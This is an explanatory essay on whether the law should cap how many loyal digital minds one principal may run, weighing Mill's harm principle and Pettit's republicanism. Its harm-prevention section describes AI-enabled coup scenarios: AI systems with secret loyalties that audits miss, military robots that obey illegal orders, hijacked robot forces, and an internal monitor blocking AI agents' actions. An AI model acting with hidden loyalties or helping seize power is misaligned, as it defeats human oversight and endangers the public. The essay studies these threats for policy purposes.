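# Liberty and rights objections to capping the number of loyal digital copies

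## What a cap on loyal copies would restrict

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be an artificial intelligence designed from scratch or an emulation, which is a working software model of a particular human brain. Software is easy to copy, so anyone with such a mind and enough computers could run thousands of copies of it. If they chose a mind disposed to put their wishes ahead of everything else, they would have a workforce, or perhaps an army, that never refuses. One proposed response is a cap, meaning a legal limit on how many loyal copies one person or body may run at the same time. Few writers have discussed such a cap directly, and much of the argument about it comes from related disputes, such as whether a state may forbid making artificial servants at all, or what happens to elections when voters can duplicate themselves.

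Whether any digital mind exists today is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that consciousness depends on the right computational structure and not on living tissue, so a sufficiently faithful emulation of a brain would be conscious. They say only that it is "not obvious" whether present and near-term AI systems are conscious. The philosopher Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, likewise reports substantial disagreement among experts. Part of the case for a cap does not depend on the answer, because a copy that feels nothing can still write code or guard a building.

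Emulations do not exist yet. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) described how researchers might make one. They would learn to model the small units of a brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) well enough to predict how each unit changes as its neighbours act on it. They would then take a real brain apart, record the state of every unit and the connections between units, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compares this to moving a program onto a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works.

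### How copying differs from having children or hiring staff

Speed is the most obvious difference. A human pregnancy lasts nine months and produces what *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) calls "a drooling baby", who then needs about two decades of care and schooling. An operator can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with a fully developed one. With enough hardware, population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

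A copy also starts out identical to its template, with the same memories, skills and dispositions, whereas parents have little say over what a child will be like. In Hanson's example, copying an emulated contract lawyer produces two contract lawyers, both ready to work that day. The two minds then diverge as their experiences differ.

Once the first version exists, the only costs of another copy are a computer and the energy to run it. Hanson points out that copying can even pay for itself. If a copy can expect to earn more than the least it would accept to live on, a lender can advance the price of its hardware and collect repayment from its wages. He expects emulated lawyers who reason this way to keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any of them will accept. On his account, economics and politics, rather than biology, limit the number of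 copies, which is why a legal limit would matter much more for copies than for human families.

An operator who wants ten thousand copies needs to find only one suitable mind, while an employer who wants ten thousand workers has to find ten thousand people, each with their own aims and the freedom to quit. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a technique with no counterpart in human employment. The operator saves the state of an emulation when it is rested and at its best, starts a copy from that state for each short task, and deletes the copy when the task is done, before it has run long enough to get tired.

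### What built-in loyalty means

A loyal copy is one of many running instances of a digital mind that puts first the aims of its principal, the person or body to whom it is loyal. This loyalty survives copying only if the mind's goals are not indexical, meaning that they do not contain a word like "I". Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI with "non-indexical" goals can be copied to yield a population of agents with identical motives. Two copies of a mind that wants a certain company to become rich would be colleagues, while two copies of a mind whose goal is "that I become rich" would be rivals.

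A principal also needs a way to know a mind's aims. Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineers will eventually design and inspect motives well enough to give a principal highly aligned agents. For emulations, Shulman suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch the software directly. Because experience might still change a copy's values later, he would replace each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state. He thinks a ruler could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force this way.

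Copies would not necessarily be loyal. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. The Cold Takes blog post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* gives several reasons why a copy might cooperate with its original: it may share the goal, it may be working for a comfortable retirement, or it may regard the two of them as one person. A copy that works only for the retirement is closer to an employee than to a loyal copy. The opposite extreme is the willing AI servant that Bales discusses, which has no desires unrelated to its servitude. A cap would cover that servant as well as copies with a fuller inner life, provided they put the principal's aims first.

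### Whose copies, and what sort of copy

A cap would restrict different kinds of principals, including companies or private people who own a designed AI, and state offices such as a police force or a tax authority. For a state office, it matters whether the copies are loyal to the office or to the person who currently holds it. Copies loyal to the person might keep obeying them after a lawful dismissal, which adds to the fear of AI-enabled coups.

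The remaining principal is an emulated person who copies herself, and she is the hardest to classify. In Hanson's story, the lawyer keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions, while her copy starts from scratch and works for itself. A cap on loyal copies would not count that copy because it has no principal. If the same lawyer made a second copy to handle her filing, and it put her interests ahead of its own, the cap would count it, though an inspector might find very little difference between the two copies.

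Copies differ in moral status too. Bostrom and Shulman give the usual definition: an entity has moral status if it, or its interests, matter to some degree for its own sake. Some copies might be tools with no moral status, like a spreadsheet. Some might have interests without being persons, as many animals do, because they can suffer or want things but lack the self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons that philosophers commonly require of a person. Others might be persons. A faithful copy of an emulated person would surely be a person if the original was. Bostrom and Shulman ask readers to consider a principle on which two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came into existence. Shulman and Bostrom concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If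 it is another instance, a cap limits how much of one person may run at once without changing the number of people.

The main objections to a cap each presuppose something about these kinds:

- The property objection, that a cap interferes with what people own, fits tools best. If the copies are persons, most people would deny that anyone can own them, and the principal is left with a claim to the hardware.
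- The objection from free expression concerns the principal's own speech when the copy is a tool that drafts and publishes on the principal's behalf. If the copy is a person, there is a second speaker to consider.
- Reproductive freedom is a claim that an emulated person might make about her copies. A company that starts ten thousand instances of a product is not obviously reproducing.
- The objection from the copies' own interest in existing needs copies that have interests, so it has no application to tools.

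The property objection is hard to combine with an objection based on the copies' interest in existing, because the first works best if copies are tools and the second works only if they are not. But people own animals, and the law still protects some of the animals' interests, so copies that have interests but are not persons could perhaps support both objections.

### What a cap would count

A cap in the sense defined above applies to copies running now, so it limits the strength a principal can field at any one moment. A limit on copies ever made would instead restrict how many minds begin and end. The difference matters because loyal copies may be short-lived. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of emulations ("ems"), predicts that most of them will be temporary copies that exist for one short task. If a principal runs 100 copies at a time and each lasts an hour,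 a year of continuous work would produce 876,000 copies without breaking a running cap of 100, while a lifetime limit of 100 would be used up in the first hour.

A principal with too many copies could comply with a cap on running copies by pausing some and keeping their saved states, without destroying any. Bostrom and Shulman already recommend storing enough information about the most advanced current AIs to reconstruct them later, so a paused copy need not be lost.

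A cap on the number of copies would also leave their speed unrestricted. Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human thought, given the hardware, and they cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would at first need only about double the hardware. If so, a principal with enough hardware for 10,000 copies could obey a cap of 100 by running each remaining copy a hundred times faster. The cap might change little for desk work, but it would be more restrictive for work that needs many copies at once, such as guarding 10,000 doors. A legislator who wanted to limit total capacity would have to limit computing power as well as copies.

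A cap on loyal copies also differs from a limit on all digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue for something closer to a general limit. They imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, and they predict that societies would soon restrict reproduction to keep their welfare systems solvent. Prospective parents might have to post a bond that covers the child's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their single vote with their duplicates. Such rules apply whether or not the new minds are loyal to anyone. A cap on loyal copies would allow any number of independent minds, including every self-employed copy of Hanson's lawyer, but would stop a principal from running a 101st servant even if that servant cost the public nothing. Hanson would rather tax copies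 than forbid them. A tax makes each additional copy more expensive but doesn't limit how many a principal can run if they can afford it.

### A worked case

Suppose twenty private principals each run 10,000 loyal copies and one state agency runs 50,000, for a total of 250,000. A legislature proposes a cap of 100 loyal copies per principal. If the cap binds all twenty-one principals, each private principal has to stop 9,900 copies and the agency has to stop 49,900, leaving at most 2,100 running. The legislature might instead grant the agency an exemption, which would let it run more copies than the cap allows others. The example leaves open whether the copies are tools or persons, so the same figures apply to both.

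Those who object to a cap include defenders of property and free expression, people who think an emulated person may copy herself as freely as others may have children, and people who give weight to the copies' own interest in existing. Chomanski (2023) takes a similar position in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, though he addresses an outright ban rather than a cap. He argues that criminal law should generally not prevent people from making artificial servants with humanlike moral status, even if making them is immoral.

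The other side includes people who want to prevent the harm a large obedient force could do, and people who object to domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere in one's choices that one cannot control. Bostrom and Shulman lean this way. They say that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate how such minds are made or change the rule of one person, one vote. But they offer this tentatively, name no number, and think it premature to call for government regulation given what is currently known.

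The two sides disagree about whether the absence of copies that are never made is a loss to someone or to the world, and therefore a reason to oppose a cap. They also disagree about whether enforcing a cap would itself concentrate power, since whoever enforces it must be able to find out what is running on other people's computers.

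## The harm-prevention case for a cap

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good or because the neighbours find the adult's conduct distasteful. Many people who would object to a cap accept some version of this harm principle, so they could not dismiss a cap that satisfies it just by appealing to liberty.

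The harm principle is easy to apply when one person hits another, but harder when a principal has 10,000 loyal copies that all draft contracts and check invoices. None of the copies does anything wrong, and starting one more would not hurt anyone. Any danger comes from what the principal could do with all of them together.

Mill's rule covers dangers as well as injuries, since he thought a "definite risk of damage" to other people could justify interference. The law has also long dealt with harms that build up from individually harmless amounts, such as smoke from household chimneys. Smoke is in one respect the harder problem, because it comes from thousands of households and none of them chose the total, while a principal who runs 10,000 copies chose that number.

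But smoke damages people's lungs without anyone deciding that it should, whereas copies that check invoices will probably hurt outsiders only if the principal later decides to misuse them. Mill faced a similar problem with the sale of poisons. He accepted that the state could ban a poison if people only ever bought it to commit murder. People also buy poisons for innocent purposes, though, and a ban would burden those buyers too. He preferred warning labels and a register in which the seller would record the buyer's name, the quantity and the purpose. By the same reasoning, a cap on copies would be justified only if the danger is serious and a milder measure would not deal with it. (Robert Nozick later argued that people who forbid a risky activity may owe compensation to those whom the ban disadvantages, which matters most to owners.)

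Some people object to a principal holding this much power even if the principal never uses it, but anyone making the harm-prevention case has to explain how the copies would harm someone.

### How a ruler could stop needing people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a small group might use AI to take over a state. The paper is about designed AI systems that outperform the best human experts, and it does not propose a cap on copies, so citing it in support of a cap extends its argument.

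The harm-prevention case starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. A ruler needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and employees report what their companies are hiding. AXRP's *46*, a podcast interview with Davidson, adds the example of Ghana, where officers who had seized power eventually handed it back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how they governed.

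Sufficiently advanced AI could replace human soldiers and officials. A leader has to keep earning these people's allegiance, but a developer could make an AI workforce loyal to one person from the start. Davidson and colleagues expect public pressure for AI systems that obey the law, especially in the army and the government, so they do not expect this to happen by default. But they worry that leaders will push for AI that is loyal to them, and that a crisis will weaken scrutiny. In one of their scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations.

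Once the replacement has happened, the old checks stop working. No soldiers or officials are left to refuse an order, and whistleblowing fails because fewer people know what is going on. Building a private army today takes many people a long time, so someone would notice, but machines could design and manufacture weapons without human involvement. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company whose robots run its factories. When the government tries to break the company up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build thousands of small armed drones. Strikes and civil disobedience would normally make it hard to govern after a coup, but the new ruler could replace the strikers with AI workers. The ruler could later replace the coup's own supporters too, and so no longer depend on anyone.

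Davidson and colleagues point out that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. In his AXRP interview, Davidson explains this with Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers do not want to fight one another, so in a crisis they try to join whichever side they expect to win. A small group that seizes the radio station and some important buildings can persuade the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded, even if most soldiers dislike it. Davidson said that secret control of 10% of military AI could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

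The harm-principle case for a cap needs an account like this, which connects a large obedient workforce to a serious injury to other people. How likely that injury is remains open. Davidson and colleagues say the mechanism depends on AI far more capable than today's and, for replacing soldiers and officials, on institutions choosing to deploy it. Their evidence about how coups work comes from human coups. They count more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in mature democracies. In those countries, Davidson worries more about heads of state who gradually remove the checks on their own power, as he thinks happened in Venezuela.

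The account also fits some principals much better than others, because the danger comes from replacing people whose refusal used to protect everyone else. Replacing 10,000 clerks at an accountancy firm may be bad for the clerks, but the public did not depend on their refusal to prevent a coup.

### How many copies a company could run

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level system. They get this range by dividing the computing power of the largest AI company by that of a human brain.

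The figure for the company's computing power is a projection by the research organisation Epoch AI of about 10²³ operations per second. This is roughly the output of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% utilisation. Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. On these figures, the company can run between one million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³).

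The calculation assumes that AI will do as much useful thinking per operation as a brain, that each copy thinks at human speed, and that the company uses all its chips to run copies. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible, partly because they expect AI systems to become more efficient than brains. They concede that a company might do better with fewer, larger systems.

The range spans a factor of 10,000, so it is a weak forecast, but even its low end is a hundred times the number of copies each private principal has in the worked case. Each copy would also supply the hours of almost five employees, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker works about 1,800.

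According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time in August 2026 on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking a series of actions. Anthropic released the figure in September 2026 with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure shows that one organisation can already run three times as many instances as a private principal in the worked case, though not that the agents are minds or are loyal to any particular person. Anthropic also says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area of research that it measured.

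### Limiting who commands military AI

In their report, Davidson and colleagues come closest to recommending a cap when they discuss the armed forces. They want governments to adopt a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and they suggest two possible ways to arrange this.

One option is to keep the existing chain of command and put many junior officers in charge of a small group of autonomous weapons each. A general who wanted to use a large force would have to go through those officers, and any of them could refuse. The other is to let a large group of weapons act together but require several people to approve its orders, with more approvals needed for a major change of objective than for a minor one. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders. Bostrom and Shulman similarly say that society should build autonomous military and security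 forces only under the joint control of several parties.

This limit applies in one domain, and even there it works differently from a cap. It restricts how much force one person can direct, but the army can still own any number of robots. It would not affect a private principal whose 10,000 copies practise law.

Davidson and colleagues mainly recommend other remedies. They want developers to put rules against helping with coups in their contracts with governments and in the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. They also recommend independent audits for secret loyalties and security measures that even senior executives cannot get around. They want several independent parties to have access to the most capable systems, so that nobody has a large advantage over everyone else, and they would share AI that is good at strategy with the public wherever possible. Sharing it could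 easily increase both the number of copies and the number of people who have them. A legislator who thinks the danger comes from one side having much stronger AI than the rest might prefer twenty principals with 10,000 copies each to only one principal with 10,000.

### Why a count measures power badly

A cap that limits only the number of copies is easy to get around, because a principal who keeps 100 of her 10,000 copies can use the spare hardware to run them a hundred times faster. If they work the hours that Davidson and colleagues use, those 100 copies do the work of nearly 49,000 full-time employees. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind experiences time in proportion to its computing speed. If they are right and the copies are conscious, each copy would experience a hundred years in every calendar year, so the cap would not reduce the total amount of experience either.

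Extra speed helps less with physical work, but much of what Davidson and colleagues fear is mental work, including weapons design, political strategy, propaganda and hacking.

Instead of running her copies faster, the principal could divide them among proxies. A hundred friends, employees or shell companies could hold 100 copies each, and all 10,000 would still obey her. She could also combine the methods, with ten proxies who each run 100 copies at ten times normal speed. The most effective proxy would not know he was one. Davidson and colleagues discuss AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve the institution that uses them while working for someone else. An inspector would count such copies against the institution instead of the person they secretly serve.

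A hacker can take over a force he does not own. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a president with exclusive access to the best hacking systems takes over the military's robots. He could do this with few copies of his own, and the robots would not have counted against his cap before the takeover.

A fixed cap also ignores improvements in what each copy can do. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that, in one possible future Anthropic describes, companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anyone who judged such a company by its headcount would underestimate it by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. A cap of 100 copies would likewise become outdated as the copies became more capable.

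Supporters of a cap could reply that the law should limit computing power instead of the number of copies. A hundred fast copies use about as much computing power as 10,000 slow ones, so running copies faster would no longer get around the cap. But the right limit would be hard to choose. On the range of brain estimates above, the equivalent of 100 copies at human speed could take anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁹ operations per second, or from just over one H100 chip to about 12,500. If the legislature set the limit at the top of that range and copies turned out to need only the lowest estimate, each principal could run a million of them at human speed. The limit would also loosen whenever someone found a more efficient way to run copies.

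Counting computing power would burden people who run no loyal copies, such as weather forecasters, unless the law exempted their work. To enforce that exemption, someone would have to check what each computer was doing. Anthropic has shown that a company can at least sort its own computing use by purpose. It reported that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research and development went to safety work in one week of July 2026, though Raj notes that Anthropic also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of a laboratory's focus on safety. An outside inspector would need access to the same private records, and choosing that inspector is also a serious problem.

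Another reply is to count separately in each domain. Faster software does not let an armed robot be in two places at once, so a limit on how many robots one person commands would be much harder to evade than a limit on lawyers. But a robot that carries boxes could later carry weapons, so Davidson and colleagues say that oversight of factories and robots should depend on what they could do, and not only on what their owners intend. That could bring a great deal of ordinary manufacturing under a rule meant for military uses. Counting by domain also does little about a head of state who takes over through elections, propaganda and selective prosecution, because political strategy has no obvious unit to count.

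To address proxies, the law would instead have to count every copy a person actually controls, whoever owns it on paper. Inspectors would then need to investigate business relationships, and perhaps the copies' own motives. Each of these repairs makes the cap a better measure of power, but also more intrusive than the legislature's original, simple limit of 100.

### Whether a less restrictive rule would be enough

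When a law limits an important right, courts in many countries ask whether less restrictive means would achieve the same purpose. Mill's register of poison sales follows similar reasoning. A cap of 100 would shut down at least 247,900 of the 250,000 copies in the worked case if it bound everyone, so its supporters need to explain why nothing milder would work.

The mildest option is to let people run as many copies as they like and punish those who misuse them. The law treats most dangerous possessions this way, but the approach is weak here. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the threat of personal punishment does not deter minds that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and they suggest that the law might have to punish the creators of such minds instead. That could deter an ordinary criminal, but not a principal who expects to control the courts within days.

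A more promising alternative is to require every copy to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to follow the law. If, as they argue, the danger is that obedient machines replace people who could refuse, then machines that refuse would restore that check. All 250,000 copies could keep working, and their principals would lose only the ability to use them for crimes, which they had no right to do anyway.

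There are several reasons why this might not be enough.

- The order may be lawful. Davidson told AXRP that it might be completely legal under current US law to program military robots to follow the commander-in-chief's instructions. A leader can also weaken the courts and the legislature through steps that are each legal. Davidson and colleagues add that some acts that help to prepare a coup, such as giving an AI system a secret loyalty, may not be crimes at present.
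- The law may be unclear. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may disagree about which of them a soldier must obey.
- The copy may not know enough. Davidson and colleagues expect AI systems to have less context than people and to be easier to fool. A principal could give them false news, or break an unlawful project into tasks that look harmless one at a time.
- Someone may have tampered with the copy. A principal with enough technical access could retrain it to ignore the rule, or give it a secret loyalty that testing doesn't reveal.

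Unclear law is especially hard for AI systems to follow. Davidson and colleagues consider training them to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, but this would give the writers too much power, since they might have intentions that nobody else can find in the text. They also consider having the systems defer to a committee, much as people defer to a court. People would stop deferring to a supreme court that declared itself the legislature too, but machines built to defer completely would keep obeying the committee, which could use them to stage a coup. If each system interpreted the law for itself, it might act on a loophole that nobody had noticed. Davidson and colleagues recommend a very large effort to test systems against strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

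Refusal may also be insufficient even when it works. If 10% of an army's robots are secretly loyal to a general and the other 90% refuse to take part, the 90% may just stand still, which Davidson thinks is what the general needs. To protect the public, they would have to resist. A rule requiring armed robots to decide for themselves when to fight other parts of their own army would be obviously dangerous.

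Supporters of a cap can also argue that identical copies are likely to fail together. Suppose that each of 10,000 human soldiers has a 1% chance of obeying an unlawful order, and that they decide independently. About 100 will obey, and there is practically no chance that all 10,000 will. If 10,000 identical copies with the same 1% chance of obeying receive the order in the same circumstances, they are all likely to decide the same way, so there is about a 1% chance that they all obey. Real soldiers watch what their comrades are doing, so their decisions are not independent, but they still differ from one another more than copies do. Bostrom and Shulman raise a related worry, that an attacker could experiment on one copy until he found a weakness and then use it against all the others. A cap of 100 would limit such a failure to 100 copies.

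But there are ways to reduce this risk without reducing the number of copies. Davidson and colleagues want militaries to buy AI from several independent developers, so that one bad supplier can't compromise the whole force. If a principal had to spread 10,000 copies evenly over ten unrelated models, a flaw in one model would affect 1,000 copies. This helps only if the models are unrelated. Davidson and colleagues warn that if all the suppliers used AI from the same company to design their systems, that company could subvert all of those systems.

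Monitoring is another alternative to a cap. At Anthropic, every action of the 30,000 agents passes through an automatic monitor before it takes effect. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or over 21,000 decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to humans. Monitoring this many agents is therefore possible, although these figures don't include harmful actions that the monitors missed. Anthropic is also monitoring its own agents. If the public fears the principal, an outsider would have to run the monitor or at least be able to check it. Anthropic says it plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices.

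A fair comparison would allow for a cap failing in practice, as these alternatives might. A head of state who can have the legal safeguards removed from an army's robots can probably also get a cap repealed or ignored. Neither an audit nor a headcount would detect copies whose loyalty is secret. Davidson and colleagues argue that safeguards are worth having even if a determined leader could remove them, because many people who might seize power would do so only if they happened to have an easy opportunity. Supporters of a cap can make the same argument, since someone who has never had 10,000 loyal copies is less likely to wonder what else the copies could do. But the argument supports the milder rules equally well, so it does not show that a cap is necessary.

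### What each side has to show

Supporters of a cap have to show that large numbers of loyal copies are dangerous in general, and not only in an army, a government or an AI company. Otherwise the harm principle supports rules only for those institutions, and gives no grounds for restricting a principal whose copies practise law. Supporters also need to justify the figure. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions, which is a reason to worry about 10,000 armed robots, but nothing in Davidson and colleagues' account supports a limit of 100 rather than 1,000. They also need a way of counting copies that still works when hardware gets faster or principals use proxies. Finally, they must show that the cap would prevent substantial harm that lawful refusal, divided command and outside monitoring would not.

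Opponents of a cap cannot rely on no copy having done anything wrong yet, because Mill's principle allows the state to act on a definite risk. They need to show that milder rules would reduce the danger about as much as a cap would, including in wartime and under a leader who wants the rules gone. If they favour copies that refuse unlawful orders, they should say what those copies would do when an order is technically legal, or when the president and the courts disagree. They also have to explain how people outside the organisation could verify that the copies would refuse.

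The two sides may also disagree about how much proof to demand before acting. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely, whereas a legislature can repeal a mistaken cap, unless enforcing it has given someone the power to block the repeal. This is a reason to act early, on incomplete evidence. But a cap would burden people immediately, and the twenty private principals in the worked case would each lose 99% of their copies without having harmed anyone.

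## The non-domination case for a cap

Someone who objects to domination can support a cap even if none of the twenty private principals will ever harm anyone. The objection is to the power that 10,000 loyal copies give a principal, whether or not she uses it. It comes from republicanism, a tradition of political thought going back to ancient Rome. The philosopher Philip Pettit set out an influential modern version in *Republicanism* (1997) and developed it in *On the People's Terms* (2012). His theory is about people and their governments, and the case for a cap applies it to principals with loyal copies.

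### Why unused power makes people unfree

Republican theorists usually begin with a slave who has a kind master. The master lets him do as he likes, so nobody interferes with him, yet few people would call him free. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, explain that the slave acts only with the master's permission and keeps his freedoms only while the master stays well disposed. They define a person as free to do something, or not to do it, to the extent that nobody else has the "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in the choice. *Digital Domination* (2025), which argues for applying this idea of liberty to AI, quotes Pettit's image of a row of open doors. People are free to go through them only if there is no doorkeeper who could close one more or less at will.

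Interference, as Pettit (2026) uses the term in *Domination and Subordination*, includes removing one of a person's options, penalizing it, deceiving the person about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics dominates that worker even during an election when she lets all her staff speak freely.

On this theory, not every inequality of power is objectionable. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. These are choices that matter for living well in a given society and that everyone can exercise at the same time. People need enough protection in these choices to look others in the eye without having reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. This "eyeball test" does not require total security. Social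 norms may be enough to keep a rich neighbour from using some of the powers that her money gives her.

### When others control a power

A power does not dominate people who control it. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) gives the example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the drinker asks for the key at midnight and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with him but does not dominate him, because the drinker set the terms. The friend would dominate the drinker if he kept the key out of spite or for what he took to be the drinker's good.

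Pettit thinks moral conviction is no better a safeguard than kindness. Someone who believes that attacking others is wrong may still attack them out of weakness or malice, so the check has to come from outside the person. Simpson notes that Pettit makes one exception, for an inner check that disables a person the way a phobia does.

No individual citizen can hold the key to the state. Pettit's answer is that citizens control it together, with equal shares, through elections, courts, protest and a readiness to resist a government that ignores them. Those who dislike a decision should have good reason to think it was just "tough luck" that it went against them, and not necessarily the result of official hostility. On this view a cap could restrict a principal without dominating her. She would have to stop 9,900 copies, but on the orders of a legislature that she and her fellow citizens control.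 (Whether the body enforcing the cap would remain under their control is a further difficulty.)

Control also has to work in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test to a superintelligent AI and concludes that a formal right to override the AI is not enough if nobody can exercise it. Central bank independence is acceptable partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. By the same reasoning, a court that can order a principal to disband her army of loyal copies does not control her if the police cannot get past them.

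### How the argument reaches a cap

A principal with a large enough loyal force could interfere with her neighbours' basic liberties whenever she chose. Her kindness does not control that power, and neither do the copies, since they put her aims first. If the courts and police cannot overcome the copies, nobody else controls it either, and she already dominates her neighbours. If the state should protect people from domination, it has a reason to reduce her force now and need not estimate how likely she is to use it.

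The argument depends heavily on what the courts and police can do. Pettit treats law as the remedy for domination among citizens. The neighbours of someone with a gun, or with 10,000 employees, can usually look her in the eye because the law protects them. If the police work well, a principal whose 10,000 copies check invoices may be no more of a problem than the gun owner or the employer, but one whose copies are armed would be.

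A principal with 10,000 copies practising law could also threaten her critics with more lawsuits than they could afford to answer, and each lawsuit might be legal. This would be a threat of a penalty in Pettit's sense, and the police could do nothing about it. The non-domination case can therefore apply to some private principals who pose little risk of a coup.

The non-domination case for a cap doesn't apply to every principal who might one day become dangerous. Pettit distinguishes a power that someone has from one that they might acquire. A power they might acquire should worry people only in proportion to how probable it is. He also holds that an agent who does not know she has the means to interfere does not yet have the power to do so. A principal may therefore dominate her neighbours through her invoice clerks if she knows she could turn the clerks against them in an afternoon, but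 not if doing so would take months of retraining and new equipment.

Republicans could accept copies that refuse unlawful orders as an alternative to a cap, but only if the principal could not remove the refusal. If she could remove it, her neighbours would depend on her choosing not to. Even if the copies always refused unlawful orders, she could still threaten her neighbours with lawsuits.

The eyeball test also gives no figure for a cap, because the right number would depend on the strength of the public authorities. A hundred armed copies might dominate a village, while 10,000 might not dominate a country with a strong army.

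### Whether an improbable attack reduces anyone's freedom

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the idea that unused power by itself makes people unfree. They think of freedom as the absence of interference, but according to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, they also hold that how free a person is now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere later.

Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, says we should measure someone's freedom by the combinations of things they can do, either together or one after another. Suppose a tyrant would jail a subject if she criticised him. She can criticise him or go home to her family, but she can't criticise him and then go home. The tyrant has removed that combination even if she stays silent and he never jails her. Kramer can therefore agree with republicans that domination usually reduces freedom.

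They disagree about a powerful person who is almost certain never to use their power. Kramer imagines a recluse who is strong enough to mistreat everyone around him but firmly unwilling to do so. Other people do not have to adjust their behaviour to suit him, and Kramer concludes that his strength does not significantly reduce their overall freedom. In a footnote he adds that this strength need not be physical. It could come from the many people who would eagerly serve the recluse as loyal subordinates if he let them.

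A principal with 10,000 copies differs from the recluse because her copies already work for her. But if she is just as unlikely to use them against anyone, Kramer's reasoning leads to much the same conclusion, that a cap would hardly increase her neighbours' freedom and would remove many of her own options.

The result may change when there are more principals. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the twenty private principals independently has a one-in-a-million chance each year of turning their copies on the public. Over thirty years, the chance that at least one does so is about 0.06%. If the annual chance for each is one in a thousand, it rises to about 45%. Carter and Kramer's account can therefore support a cap, but only with evidence about how likely an attack is, which brings the argument close to the harm-prevention case.

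According to Goldwater, Carter and Kramer concede that, on their account, whether someone will interfere with a slave is a contingent matter of probability. Pettit thinks this misses what makes a slave unfree. If a kind master were certain never to interfere, Carter and Kramer would have difficulty explaining what freedom the slave lacked.

Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, suggests that the two accounts might give the same verdicts because they describe the same thing, or because they describe different things that usually occur together. The accounts could disagree about loyal copies. If the principal were herself an emulation, inspectors might be able to establish from her motives that she would almost certainly never attack. That would remove most of the grounds for a cap on Carter and Kramer's view, but on Pettit's view she would still dominate her neighbours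 unless the inspectors found that she was incapable of choosing to attack.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny offers another explanation of what is wrong with having a kind master. In Pettit's account of the dispute, Kolodny thinks people mainly object to being someone else's inferior, and a powerful person can avoid putting others in that position by declining to use or welcome their power. Pettit replies that if inferiority were the problem, it would be enough for Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House* that her husband was entirely well disposed and perhaps regretted the power the law gave him. Applied to digital copies, Kolodny's view suggests that a modest principal might be able to keep all of hers.

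### Whether everyone is dominated already

Simpson objects more radically that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with the slave on his own, though any two could do it together. If one master is ready to interfere and the other two are kind, the slave clearly depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson argues that if all three were kind, they would still dominate the slave, who would still be wise to ingratiate himself with all of them. The only difference between the cases is one master's intentions, and on Pettit's theory good intentions do not make anyone free.

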